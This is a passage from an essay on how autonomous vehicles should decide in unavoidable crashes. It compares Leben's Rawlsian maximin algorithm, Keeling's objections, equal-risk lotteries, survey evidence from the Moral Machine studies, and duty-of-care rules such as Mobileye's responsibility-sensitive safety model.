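*Maximin* picks the action whose worst-off person does best, without adding up harms. Leben's algorithm uses this rule, which he took from the American political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked what principles of justice people would agree on in an imaginary situation he called the original position, where they choose from behind a *veil of ignorance*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the veil deprives them of all knowledge of their personal characteristics and circumstances, so that they judge impartially.

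Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, measures harm by the loss of *primary goods*, which are things people need whatever else they want, such as life, health and opportunity. For life and health, the measure is the chance of survival, which software would estimate from records of similar incidents. For example, the records might show that 1% of people survived a certain kind of collision at 50 miles an hour and 95% survived it at 10. Leben lets the machine consider a person's age and size, because they affect survival, but forbids it to consider race, religion or occupation.

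The algorithm then has four steps:

1. Find the lowest survival chance under each action.
2. Select the action for which that lowest figure is highest.
3. If two actions tie, cross out one copy of the tied figure from each and compare the next lowest. Repeat this if necessary.
4. If the lists turn out to be identical, choose at random.

Maximin with this way of breaking ties is called *leximin*. The table applies it to the invented crash.

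| Action | Survival chances, lowest first | Highest individual risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Brake in lane | 0.65, 0.65, 1, 1 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Swerve left | 0.40, 1, 1, 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Swerve right | 0.50, 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The car brakes, because 0.65 is the highest of the three lowest figures. Braking also has the most expected deaths, so the two rules rank the options in nearly opposite orders.

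The two rules can lead to very different numbers of expected deaths. *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* works through a case with one passenger and four pedestrians. If the car slows down but stays on course, each pedestrian's chance of survival falls from 0.99 to 0.05. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger's falls from 0.99 to 0.01. The algorithm keeps the car on course because the lowest chance of survival is then 0.05 rather than 0.01, although this means about 3.8 expected deaths instead of about 1. If the 0.05 and the 0.01 were swapped, the algorithm would steer the car into the wall.

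No crash database would let a machine reliably distinguish a 5% chance of survival from a 1% chance during an emergency. Under maximin, an error of four percentage points in one estimate can lead to nearly three more deaths. Harm minimisation is also sensitive to small errors when two totals are close, but a mistake then matters little, because the two actions are about equally good by the rule's own standard.

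According to the post, Leben replies to the result itself that any moral rule will seem wrong somewhere if people follow it consistently, and that this rule seems less strange to someone who really doesn't know which of the five people she is. The first point is true, but it applies equally to every rival rule, so the reply depends on the second.

### What would people choose behind the veil?

Leben thinks self-interested people behind the veil of ignorance would choose maximin because any of them might end up worst off. For example, nobody would agree to enslave Norwegians if they might be Norwegian.

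The economist John Harsanyi started from much the same situation and reached a different conclusion. Suppose there are *N* people and you have an equal chance of being each of them. As Hübner and White explain, your expected utility is then

(*U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ) / *N*

where *U*ᵢ is how well person *i* does and the sum runs over all *N* people. This is the same as the average utility of the group. A self-interested person should therefore want the highest average, even if somebody does very badly. In the invented crash there are four people, so you would have a 17.5% chance of dying if the car brakes and a 12.5% chance if it hits the wall. Harsanyi's chooser takes the wall. (Gogoll and Müller defend harm minimisation in a similar way.)

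Leben accepts that Harsanyi would be right if people behind the veil knew how many of them were in each position, but he denies that they should know. If you knew that only one person in fifty was paralysed, you could treat paralysis as a 2% risk and take it, so your interests would no longer be the same as a paralysed person's. Behind what Leben calls a "thick" veil, you know that someone is paralysed but not whether it is one person or nearly everyone. You can't calculate an average, so you guard against the worst outcome.

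Johan Gustafsson argues, in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, that people who lacked these probabilities would still reject Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. In some cases, he argues, they could see that adopting it was in nobody's individual interest. *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness* replies that Gustafsson assumes, without justification, that what is rational for one person is also rational for a group. So it isn't settled that a thick veil leads to Rawls's principle, let alone to a crash algorithm.

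Leben also has an argument that doesn't depend on the veil. He thinks morality evolved to help self-interested creatures cooperate, and that moral theories should be judged by how well they do this. Imagine two players who get 2 points each if they cooperate. If one cheats while the other cooperates, the cheat gets 1,000 and the victim gets nothing. A rule that maximises the total requires the victim to accept this outcome. Maximin requires both players to cooperate, because the worse-off player then gets 2 points instead of 0.

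This is a fair criticism of maximising totals in that game, but it doesn't transfer easily to crashes. Cooperation is valuable because it leaves both players better off than if each looked after himself. In the invented crash, no action is better for everyone than another. The pedestrians, the cyclist and the passenger can't gain by cooperating at that point, and all that remains to be decided is who bears the risk.

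### Keeling's objections

In *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Keeling (2017) criticised the first version of the algorithm, which Leben had published in an article. He argued in part that Leben can't rely on Rawls. People in Rawls's original position choose principles for the basic institutions of a society, not particular distributions of goods, still less the possible outcomes of one accident. Rawls said it would be "simply irrational" to use maximin for every decision under uncertainty. He thought it suited the original position because of three special conditions, and Keeling argues that a crash meets none of them.

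Rawls required that people have no idea how likely they are to be in any given position. They must also be able to guarantee themselves a minimum satisfactory enough that they care little about getting more. Braking in the invented crash guarantees everyone at least a 65% chance of survival, which is too low to be satisfactory. Finally, the other options must have outcomes far worse than this minimum. Rawls was thinking of slavery, which a principle of maximising the total might allow. In a crash, somebody is likely to face a serious risk of death whichever rule the car follows.

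Keeling argues that Leben's veil of ignorance causes a problem whether or not the people behind it know how many of them share each survival chance. If they don't know, they can't properly assess the options. Suppose that staying on course would certainly kill the passenger and four pedestrians, while swerving would certainly kill only the passenger. People behind the veil would know only that someone is sure to die either way, so they would choose at random, even though swerving saves four people and makes nobody worse off. But if they do know the numbers, Rawls's reason for maximin no longer applies. Keeling accuses Leben of rigging the veil so that maximin is the only rule people could choose.

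Leben's book deals with Keeling's example by revising the rule. The earlier version crossed out every copy of a tied figure, which Leben came to see as a mistake. It would rank giving three people 1, 2 and 2 units of some good equally with giving them 1, 1 and 2, though the first is better for one person and worse for nobody. The revised rule solves this problem by crossing out one copy at a time. Under it, the car swerves in Keeling's case and saves the five in the standard trolley case. Leben justifies the change partly with Scanlon's point that a person can complain if her life makes no difference to the decision.

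But this repair conflicts with Leben's answer to Harsanyi. People can't approve a rule that crosses out one copy at a time unless they know how many copies there are, and Leben hid that number from them to answer Harsanyi. He says that numbers matter only when the losses are equal, whoever you might turn out to be. That is a reasonable moral view, but ignorance would no longer lead self-interested people to it, so Leben needs another argument for it.

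### Certain injury against a tiny risk of death

Keeling also argues that the algorithm gives bad results even if Rawls is left out of it. His first example involves only the passenger. If the car swerves left, she is certain to survive with a debilitating lifelong injury. If it swerves right, she has a 1% chance of dying and a 99% chance of being unharmed. An algorithm that compares only the chances of survival swerves left, and would do so even if the risk of death were one in ten thousand.

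Most people would rather take the risk. The continuity axiom of the standard theory of rational choice implies that if you prefer being unharmed to being disabled, and being disabled to being dead, you would accept some small enough chance of death to avoid certain disability. Daskal (2015) argues in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity* that this axiom is central to the disagreement between Harsanyi and Rawls, so a follower of Rawls might reject it. That would be hard to do on the road, because people risk death every time they travel, usually for something much less important than avoiding a disability. Leben also points out that most of us willingly accept the small risk of flying.

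Changing the measure is easier. Keeling suggests calculating each person's expected utility, with injuries included, and then choosing the action that gives the worst-off person the highest figure. Leben's book offers an alternative measure that also counts lost opportunity, including damage to a person's sight or movement. A guaranteed loss of half someone's opportunities would then outweigh a 1% loss in her chance of survival. Either change would answer the objection while keeping maximin, but both bring back the problem of comparing disability with death.

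### One percentage point for the worst-off

Keeling's next objection is more damaging. If the car swerves left, its passenger will certainly die and twenty pedestrians will be unharmed. If it swerves right, the passenger has a 99% chance of dying and all twenty pedestrians will certainly suffer debilitating, lifelong injuries. The algorithm swerves right, and would do the same if there were two hundred pedestrians.

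Leben had anticipated cases like this, and replied that they were unlikely and that he would always rather be one of the injured pedestrians than the passenger. Keeling answers that a twenty-first pedestrian would not change the calculation, so the algorithm gives her claim no weight. He also points out that he would rather lose a limb than die, but this doesn't mean he should remove a limb from everyone on the planet to save one life.

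The same difficulty arises when the only harm is death. Suppose a car is going so fast that its passenger is in great danger whatever it does. Hitting a wall gives her a 0.90 chance of dying and endangers nobody else. Staying on the road gives her a 0.89 chance and gives each of ten pedestrians a 0.40 chance. Under maximin, the car stays on the road because 0.89 is lower than 0.90. This raises the passenger's chance of survival by one percentage point and the expected number of pedestrian deaths from zero to four.

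A defender of Leben's approach could revise the rule to compare how much each person would lose by not getting the option that is best for her, rather than how badly off she would be. The passenger could then complain about one percentage point of extra risk if the car hits the wall, while each pedestrian could complain about forty if it stays on the road. Each pedestrian's complaint is stronger than the passenger's, so the car should hit the wall, and this comparison doesn't require adding up different people's losses. In the invented crash, the revised rule still selects braking, because everyone has some option that carries no risk for them.

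This seems to be the best reply, and it fits Keeling's aim, which is to improve rules of this kind and not to defend utilitarianism. But suppose the passenger would face a 0.50 risk at the wall and none on the road, while each of ten pedestrians would face a 0.49 risk on the road and none at the wall. The passenger has the strongest individual complaint, by one percentage point, so the car would brake, and the expected number of deaths would be 4.9 instead of 0.5. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to let the number of people count even when their losses are unequal, perhaps by giving some weight to each rule.

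Applying maximin crash by crash may not help the people who are worst-off on the roads. *Towards Just AI Systems* makes the general point that satisfying Rawls's difference principle in each model doesn't guarantee that it is satisfied overall. If cars met the invented crash a hundred times, Leben's algorithm would make them brake every time. About seventy pedestrians would die, and no passengers or cyclists, even though the rule is meant to protect whoever is worst-off.

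### Equal chances

In his last objection, Keeling grants Leben everything else, including maximin and the use of survival chances, but argues that Leben's algorithm still isn't the best way to help the worst-off. For example, if the car swerves left, Anne has no chance of survival and Bob has a 70% chance. If it swerves right, Anne has a 60% chance and Bob has a 1% chance. Leben's algorithm swerves right because the lowest chance of survival is then 1% instead of zero.

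The car could instead decide by a weighted lottery. Let *x* be the probability that it swerves left. Bob's chance of survival is then 0.7*x* + 0.01(1 − *x*), and Anne's is 0.6(1 − *x*). When *x* is about 0.457, each has a 32.6% chance, which is far better for the worst-off person than 1%. Leben already lets the car choose at random when two lists are identical, so he can't object that a machine is unable to run a lottery.

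The same method works for the invented crash. If the car brakes with a probability of about 0.44, swerves left with 0.26 and hits the wall with 0.31, each of the four people has about a 15% chance of dying. Under Leben's algorithm, each pedestrian has a 35% chance. Expected deaths also fall, from 0.70 to about 0.61, though they remain above the 0.50 expected if the car always hits the wall.

Leben could reply that the lottery makes people equal only until the car draws the result. If the car then swerves left, the cyclist has a 60% chance of dying, and it is little comfort to her that it might have done something else. But a 65% chance of survival is also a kind of lottery, since the person will end up either alive or dead. If that chance is worth something to her before the collision, a chance that the car will miss her altogether seems to be worth something too.

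## Rules that disregard who people are: coin tosses, taking turns and staying on course

Keeling's lottery uses each person's risk of dying and nothing else about them. Many people think a crash rule should likewise ignore personal characteristics such as age, sex and job. Leaving these out of a decision is called *impartiality*.

### What impartiality leaves open

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, use the philosopher Bernard Gert's definition of impartiality, under which a choice is impartial if a certain sort of consideration does not influence it. Suppose a car is heading for a woman and can save her only by swerving into a man. Impartiality rules out choosing by sex but does not settle whether the car should swerve.

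A designer therefore has to add a decision rule, and several rules are impartial. The car could choose at random, alternate between swerving and not swerving, stay on course, or always swerve right. It could also save as many people as possible, but that rule doesn't settle this case because one person dies either way. If the car stays on course, the woman will certainly die, while a coin toss gives her an even chance of surviving.

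Earlier researchers said that people who want a car to ignore age or sex want "equality". Paulo and colleagues think this word makes it hard to tell the rules apart. Staying on course gives the woman neither an equal outcome nor an equal chance, but it is impartial, because the car would also have stayed on course if the man had been in front.

Some cases need two rules together. In one example, a car will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. A lottery over all three options could kill both, while a rule to save the most lives excludes staying on course but doesn't choose a direction. The obvious solution is to discard the option that kills both and toss a coin between the other two.

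What counts as a personal characteristic is less obvious. On a looser view of impartiality, a car may consider differences that are morally relevant, and somebody might argue that a doctor's usefulness is one. People would then have to agree on which differences are relevant. Even a strict ban on considering personal characteristics, like the one in Germany's law on autonomous driving, can be unclear. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* points out that the law doesn't define the term, so it is unclear whether crossing against a red light counts. Age can also affect the car's choice through estimates of survival, as it does in Leben's algorithm, unless the car uses the same estimate for everyone.

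A rule that ignores people's characteristics doesn't guarantee that the whole system treats them alike. Hölzer notes that children, being smaller, are harder for sensors to detect, and that training data may include too few examples of some groups. To find and reduce such errors, engineers have to label people in the data by characteristics that the car should ignore in a crash, such as size or skin tone, and check the results separately for each group.

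### Drawing lots in the invented crash

The simplest lottery gives every action the same odds. In the invented crash, the car would brake, swerve at the cyclist or hit the wall, each with a probability of one third. The cyclist's risk of dying would be 0.60 / 3 = 0.20, the passenger's about 0.17 and each pedestrian's about 0.12. Expected deaths would be 0.60, the average of the figures for the three actions (0.70, 0.60 and 0.50).

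Each action is equally likely to be chosen, but the people do not face equal risks. Their risks also depend on how the software counts actions. If it lists a gentle swerve into the cyclist and a sharp one as separate options, each with a 0.60 chance of killing her, two of the four options endanger her. Her risk of death rises to 0.30, although nothing on the road has changed. A trajectory planner may compare many paths, so such changes in risk would happen constantly.

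Keeling's method avoids the problem by equalising people's risks. Let *b*, *l* and *w* be the probabilities of braking, swerving left and hitting the wall. The lottery has to satisfy

0.35*b* = 0.60*l* = 0.50*w*, with *b* + *l* + *w* = 1

Call the shared risk *r*. Then *b* = *r*/0.35, *l* = *r*/0.60 and *w* = *r*/0.50, and since these add up to 1,

*r* = 1 / (1/0.35 + 1/0.60 + 1/0.50) ≈ 0.153

The probabilities are about 0.44, 0.26 and 0.31, which add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding. If the software finds a second, equally dangerous path into the cyclist, it splits the 0.26 between the two paths, so her risk stays the same.

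| Rule | Each pedestrian | Cyclist | Passenger | Expected deaths |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stay in lane and brake | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Fewest expected deaths | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Equal odds for each action | 0.117 | 0.20 | 0.167 | 0.60 |
| Equal risk for each person | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.61 |

Compared with always hitting the wall, the equal-risk lottery cuts the highest individual risk from 0.50 to about 0.15, but it leads to about eleven more deaths over a hundred such crashes. The increase is this small only because the three actions have similar expected death tolls. If a car had to kill either one person or ten, equal risk would mean tossing a coin, and expected deaths would be 5.5 instead of 1.

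A designer could limit the additional expected deaths by drawing lots only among actions that come close to the minimum. If "close" means within 0.10, the invented crash becomes a coin toss between the cyclist and the wall. Expected deaths fall to 0.55, but the cyclist's risk rises to 0.30, higher than in either of the other lotteries, while the pedestrians who stepped out against the light face no risk. The cyclist could reasonably ask why the margin was 0.10 and not 0.05, which would have excluded her from the draw.

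A lottery is also difficult to carry out. If the planner drew a new lot in every cycle, the car might begin to swerve left, switch to the right and then brake. The planner would have to draw once and keep to the result, even though the estimated risks that set the odds would still be changing.

### Are people owed an equal chance?

Taurek thought a coin toss appropriate because each person has as much to lose as any other. The British philosopher John Broome gave lotteries a fuller defence in 1990. He argued that a person has a claim to something when it is owed to her, not merely when giving it to her would do good, and that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If several people have equal claims to one kidney, only one can receive it, but a lottery can at least give each of them a chance.

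*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) applies Broome's account to software that allocates scarce goods. It argues that a lottery, weighted if necessary, best respects people's claims when more of them deserve a good than can receive it.

A crash isn't much like the allocation of a kidney, since the cyclist wants the car to leave her alone, not to help her. But if the company is in the position of Foot's driver, it owes the pedestrians and the passenger the same duty not to injure them, and it can't keep that duty to everyone. Their claims are then of the same kind, so Broome's argument seems to apply. That argument supports equal chances only if the claims are equally strong, though, and the cyclist may say that hers is stronger because she was riding lawfully.

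Broome also held that fairness is one consideration among several, so a fair lottery can be the wrong choice if it does too much harm. This seems right for crashes. Eleven more deaths in a hundred crashes is a serious harm, but somebody could defend accepting them to avoid putting all the danger on passengers. Tossing a coin between one person and ten would be much harder to defend.

A lottery can also take numbers into account. Suppose a car must hit either one person or a group of three, and will kill everyone it hits. If each person gets one ticket and the car spares the side that holds the winning ticket, the three have a 75% chance of surviving and the one has a 25% chance. Expected deaths are 1.5, compared with 2 for a coin toss and 1 for always saving the three. This answers Scanlon's complaint on behalf of the extra person, because each additional person improves her side's odds.

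The business ethicist Tobey Scharding wants cars to follow a rule with a similar result. The "recognize everyone's interests" algorithm will probably kill fewer people, but it doesn't choose on numbers alone. Scharding thinks choosing that way would disrespect the humanity of those in the smaller group. The one-ticket lottery also has both features. It's doubtful that the lottery shows the lone person more respect, since she still has a 75% chance of dying, and in a quarter of such crashes three people die so that she can have her chance.

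*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* bases another argument for lotteries on uncertainty. If software always acts on its top-ranked prediction, it treats that prediction as more certain than it is. Its data may also be skewed so that it repeatedly underestimates some people's claims. In the invented crash, suppose the true risk at the wall is 0.65, not 0.50. A car that always minimises expected deaths will keep hitting the wall, and passengers will bear all the harm from the mistake. With a lottery, the car would hit the wall less often.

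This is a good reason to worry about fixed rules, but it concerns who suffers from errors, not how many people die. On the best available estimates, choosing at random among several actions can never lead to fewer expected deaths than taking the best of them. Engineers who suspect that their figures for passengers are wrong would do better to correct them than to draw lots.

### Taking turns

Taking turns divides harm more evenly than chance. In two similar crashes, a coin toss will put the danger on the same side both times in half of cases, while a car that takes turns never will. If cars met the invented crash three hundred times and rotated through the three actions, they would take each exactly a hundred times, and people would face the same average risks as in the equal-odds lottery.

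One car may never have a second crash, so the company would have to count turns across its whole fleet. Anyone with access to the count would know what the car in the next crash would do. The cyclist whose turn had come would have a chance of being missed only in the sense that she didn't know it was her turn. The company would also have to decide which crashes are similar enough to belong to the same rotation, since a crash with two pedestrians and a cyclist might never happen again in quite that form.

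It also matters what the cars alternate between. A car can switch between braking and swerving without knowing who is on the road. But Paulo and colleagues asked people about a car that alternates between running over a doctor and running over a homeless person. That car would have to tell the two apart, so its decision would depend on the kind of fact that impartiality excludes.

### Staying on course

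The simplest impartial rule is not to swerve. People usually defend it by distinguishing killing from letting die. The philosopher Patrick Lin told Scientific American, in *Survey Polls the World*, that inaction is acceptable in the trolley problem because letting someone die is a lesser evil than killing them. He added that this default has limits, for example if the choice is between one person and ten.

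That defence suits a bystander better than a car. In Thomson's later example of a car with failed brakes, a motorist who takes his hands off the wheel kills the five people ahead rather than merely letting them die. A company whose car drives into two pedestrians is in much the same position. It is also unclear what would count as inaction for a driverless car, which selects a path in every cycle. The car has to steer to stay in its lane on a bend, and braking is also an action.

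A better argument for the rule is practical. A car that brakes in its lane doesn't need to count the people around it or estimate who would survive. Other road users can anticipate what it will do, and braking makes any collision less violent. Hölzer argues that braking should be the default, rather than evasive action.

But the rule always puts the harm on whoever is in front, which in the invented crash means the two pedestrians. Braking in lane doesn't favor one pedestrian over another, but over a whole fleet, people who often cross roads on foot would bear more of the danger than people who mostly ride in cars.

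### The Moral Machine

The case for each rule has so far rested on argument, but researchers have also asked the public. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used a website to collect 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Each picture showed a driverless car that could not avoid killing someone, and the visitor chose between two outcomes. The characters differed in nine ways, including age, sex, fitness, social status, number and whether they were crossing legally.

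The researchers used *conjoint analysis*, which estimates how much each feature matters from many choices between bundles of features. For age, they compared how often people spared younger characters with how often they spared older ones, averaging over everything else in the pictures. The strongest preferences were for saving people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People also preferred to spare those who were crossing legally, those of higher status, fit people and women, and they had a weak preference for inaction.

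Visitors could not answer that the car should ignore one of these features. They also had information no car would have. PBS noted in *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?* that the pictures left no doubt about the characters' physical condition or chances of death.

The averages are also hard to interpret because a modest overall preference for women could mean that nearly everyone leans slightly towards saving them, or that a minority always saves them while everyone else pays no attention to sex. A company choosing a rule would want to know which.

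### Adding a third answer

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether the forced choice had produced the apparent preference for unequal treatment. Their first study asked 2,352 people, in samples chosen to resemble the British and American populations, about one feature at a time. Some participants had to say which group a car should kill, while others could also answer that it should treat both groups' lives equally.

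When forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% of people saved the women. When equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it for men and women and 77.3% chose it for people of different ages, according to Paulo and colleagues. Hölzer reports a similar change for social status, where the share who would save the person of higher status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%.

The wording favored the third answer, however. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues pointed out in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) that the first two answers used the word "kill" and the third did not. An equally accurate version of the third, that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", might have appealed to fewer people.

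Bigman and Gray had tried to deal with this in a second study, of 843 Americans, where the third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature. Most people still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But with the new wording, according to Awad and colleagues, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study on half of the questions. On age it fell to 61.1%.

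In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One would consider only features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger and whether the car would have to swerve. The other would also consider age, sex and status. 89.9% chose the car that ignored personal features. That is good evidence against using the whole list of preferences from the Moral Machine, but people had to accept or reject the personal features all together, so someone who wanted a car to save children but ignore everything else about people could not say so.

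Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from their own website. After thirteen decisions, visitors could set a slider for each of the nine dimensions, with the midpoint favouring neither side. Among 585,531 people who used the sliders, the most common setting was the midpoint for sex, fitness, status and inaction, but not for age, number or crossing legally. The sliders clearly contradicted the earlier choices only on status, where those choices had favoured people of higher status.

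The sliders avoid the loaded word but introduce another bias. Each slider started at a rough estimate of the user's preference based on their earlier choices, so anyone who left it alone appeared to confirm those choices. The researchers therefore also looked at only the people who had moved the relevant slider, and found the same pattern.

The results on sex, fitness and status are fairly clear. Most people say that a car should ignore these when a survey gives them that option. The results on age depend on how researchers ask the question, so a single survey can't show whether the public wants cars to save the young.

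### Two disputed percentages

Paulo and Kirchmair's book cites Bigman and Gray for the finding that 81.6% of people would still save the larger group when they could choose equal treatment, while 17.9% preferred equal treatment. Hölzer thinks the book reversed the figures, because he reads the supplementary table for Bigman and Gray's second study as showing that 81.6% wanted equal treatment. If he is right, the book loses an important part of its evidence that most people want cars to protect the larger group.

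The published exchange makes his reading unlikely. Awad and colleagues wrote that equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving many or few. Their example comes from the first study, so it doesn't settle what happened in the second. But Bigman and Gray wrote that the only substantial difference between the two studies concerned lawfulness. A drop from a majority for saving more lives to 17.9% would have been a far larger difference, and they would almost certainly have mentioned it. Bigman is also a co-author of the 2025 paper, which describes his earlier work as suggesting a preference for saving more lives. Checking the supplementary table would settle the question, but the book's version fits the article much better.

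### Chance, turns or inaction?

People can want a car to ignore sex without wanting it to toss a coin, though some researchers have treated the two preferences as the same. Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara (2021) found that people were more outraged by cars that deliberately killed members of a particular group than by cars that killed at random, even when the victims' group was not one they favoured. Anja Bodenschatz, Matthias Uhl and Gari Walkowitz (2021) also found a preference for random outcomes, both in hypothetical choices and in choices with real incentives.

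Paulo and colleagues suspected that people liked chance for its impartiality. In November 2023 they recruited 102 people online and gave each nine versions of a crash in which a car with faulty brakes must kill one of two people. The pair was a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, or a man and a woman. Participants could save either person or pick a third answer, which was sometimes random choice, sometimes alternation and sometimes inaction. The table shows how often they picked the third answer.

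| Version | Chose the impartial answer |
|---|---:|
| All nine | 68% |
| Inaction | 76% |
| Random choice | 67% |
| Alternation | 61% |
| Man or woman | 90% |
| Doctor or homeless person | 74% |
| Child or elderly person | 41% |

Inaction did better than either of the other rules, and the differences were statistically significant. So people don't seem to want a lottery for its own sake. They also don't seem to care only about impartiality, since in that case all three rules should have done equally well. Paulo and colleagues suggest that inaction appeals to people because nobody deliberately decides to kill.

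This evidence on the choice between rules is weaker than it may look, because participants never compared inaction with a coin toss directly. They chose between each rule and saving a particular person, and the researchers inferred which rule was more attractive from how often people chose it. The sample of 102 was also small, though each person answered nine times. Because every version set one life against one, the results can't show whether people would still prefer inaction if staying on course killed three people and swerving killed one.

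Participants saved the child in about 59% of their answers, whereas 61% to 77% of people in the earlier studies had chosen equal treatment of old and young. Paulo and colleagues think the wording may explain the difference, because it's easier to agree that a car should treat people equally than that it should keep going and run over a child.

### What survey answers can justify

People's answers also change with their point of view and how they decide. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, found both effects in seven studies. When participants decided intuitively, they moved towards deontological judgements, which depend on duties and prohibitions more than outcomes. Azim Shariff, one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, told Scientific American that nobody knows how preferences in an online game translate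 into behaviour.

Even perfectly stable answers would show only what people think is fair. Hölzer warns that inferring what is fair from that alone confuses an "is" with an "ought". If 59% of the whole population wanted cars to spare the young, an elderly pedestrian could still object that the majority had voted to put the danger on her, and a larger majority would not answer her objection. Bigman and Gray make a similar point about race. If the Moral Machine had forced people to choose between black and white pedestrians, the results might well have revealed a racial bias, but this wouldn't mean that people want racist cars.

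Surveys still have more modest uses. They can disprove a company's claim that everybody would accept its rule, and they can help a regulator predict whether a rule will cause outrage. *How does the method change what we measure?* adds that they can show where intuitions conflict with moral theories or regulations and supply starting values for formal models of decisions, though it denies that they provide a blueprint for cars. Surveys are best at testing claims about what people think, and advocates of lotteries sometimes make such claims. Someone who defends a coin toss by saying that the public wants one now has to explain why people chose inaction more often.

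These surveys mostly asked about certain deaths, whereas the invented crash involves unequal risks. They also left out the equal-risk lottery, so there is no evidence of whether people would accept about eleven more deaths in a hundred crashes to have it. The survey question closest to the invented crash is about lawfulness. In Bigman and Gray's second study, 53.1% wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it, even though they could have told it to ignore the difference. So slightly more than half might want the car to protect the cyclist rather than the pedestrians who stepped out against the light. Whether breaking a traffic rule weakens someone's claim to be spared depends on what road users owe one another.

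## Rules based on traffic law and duty of care

The law partly defines what road users owe one another through the *duty of care*, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. It binds pedestrians and cyclists as well as drivers. California's standard jury instructions, for example, require drivers to look out for pedestrians, obstacles and other vehicles, and to control the speed and movement of their own vehicles. J. Christian Gerdes, an emeritus professor of mechanical engineering at Stanford, thinks this duty can also settle what a driverless car should do when it can't avoid a crash. In *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, he argues that society has already decided how safe such cars have to be through what it asks of human drivers.

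### Leaving other people out of it

Gerdes worked out the proposal with collaborators at Ford. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) ranks the proposal's principles. Above all, the car must keep its duty of care to every road user, and it may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another. Subject to that, it may break a traffic rule if that is the only way to avoid an imminent collision and obeying the rule would do more harm. Otherwise, it must obey the traffic code.

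The permission to break rules comes from the legal defence of necessity. In Florida, a driver who pleads necessity must show that the danger was real and imminent, that there was no reasonable lawful way to avoid it, and that the harm avoided outweighed the harm caused. Courts have also read some traffic rules flexibly. In Texas, a driver who leaves his lane to avoid a fallen branch or a straying cyclist commits no offence if doing so was prudent.

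To put this into software, engineers draw margins around the car. The *duty-of-care envelope* is the smallest distance from another road user that still counts as reasonable care, given the speed, the road surface and whether the other party is, say, a pedestrian or a lorry. The *collision envelope* is the car's own outline, plus a buffer for sensor error. Anyone who comes inside these margins, or whom the planner expects to, becomes the *imminent hazard*. When the planner predicts a collision, it goes through these steps:

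1. Look for a path that avoids the collision, obeys the traffic code and keeps everyone outside the duty-of-care envelope.
2. If there is none, accept passing too close to the imminent hazard, but to nobody else.
3. If that fails too, consider breaking the traffic code, as long as the path avoids the collision, brings nobody else into the envelope and ends with the car back within the rules or safely stopped.
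4. If every path fails, brake and steer as hard as the car can to soften the collision, still without bringing anyone else in.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out on a two-lane road, too close for the car to stop. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car crosses the double yellow line and misses him. If there is oncoming traffic, the car stays in its lane and brakes, hitting him at a lower speed. Gerdes told Stanford HAI that the car should resolve the conflict "with the person who created it", using all its physical abilities to avoid him "without dragging anybody else into it".

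In the invented crash, the two pedestrians stepped out against a red light, so they are the imminent hazard. Swerving left would endanger the cyclist. Whether the car may swerve into the wall is less clear, because the principles concern other road users and barely cover the car's own passenger. But D'Amato and colleagues write that a car facing one collision "will not intentionally create another collision to resolve the first", and driving into a wall is a collision. So the car brakes, although braking has the most expected deaths. D'Amato and colleagues accept that their principles don't guarantee the best outcome.

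In return, the car needs much less information. It doesn't have to estimate anyone's chance of survival, so it won't choose to hit a cyclist because she is wearing a good helmet. It brakes for one pedestrian or for two, so it makes the same choice even if its sensors miss the second pedestrian. That mistake changed the choice of a car minimising expected deaths.

The ban on creating a second collision goes too far, though. Taken literally, it would require even an empty car to brake and endanger the pedestrians rather than hit the wall, because the principles count any collision as harm, however minor. Amending them to count only collisions that endanger people would be easy.

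D'Amato and colleagues also claim Thomson's support, because she cited Ronald Dworkin's remark that rights trump utility. But her views fit theirs awkwardly, since even in her later work she holds that a driver who won't sacrifice himself must steer towards one person rather than five.

### Mobileye's safe distances

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, expressed the duty of care mathematically in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, *responsibility-sensitive safety* (RSS), has five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

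For the first rule, they calculate how much space a car needs behind the one in front. Let *v* be the rear car's speed and *u* the front car's. The rear car takes *ρ* seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to *a* in that time, and then brakes at *b* or harder. The front car brakes at *B* at most. The safe distance is

*vρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

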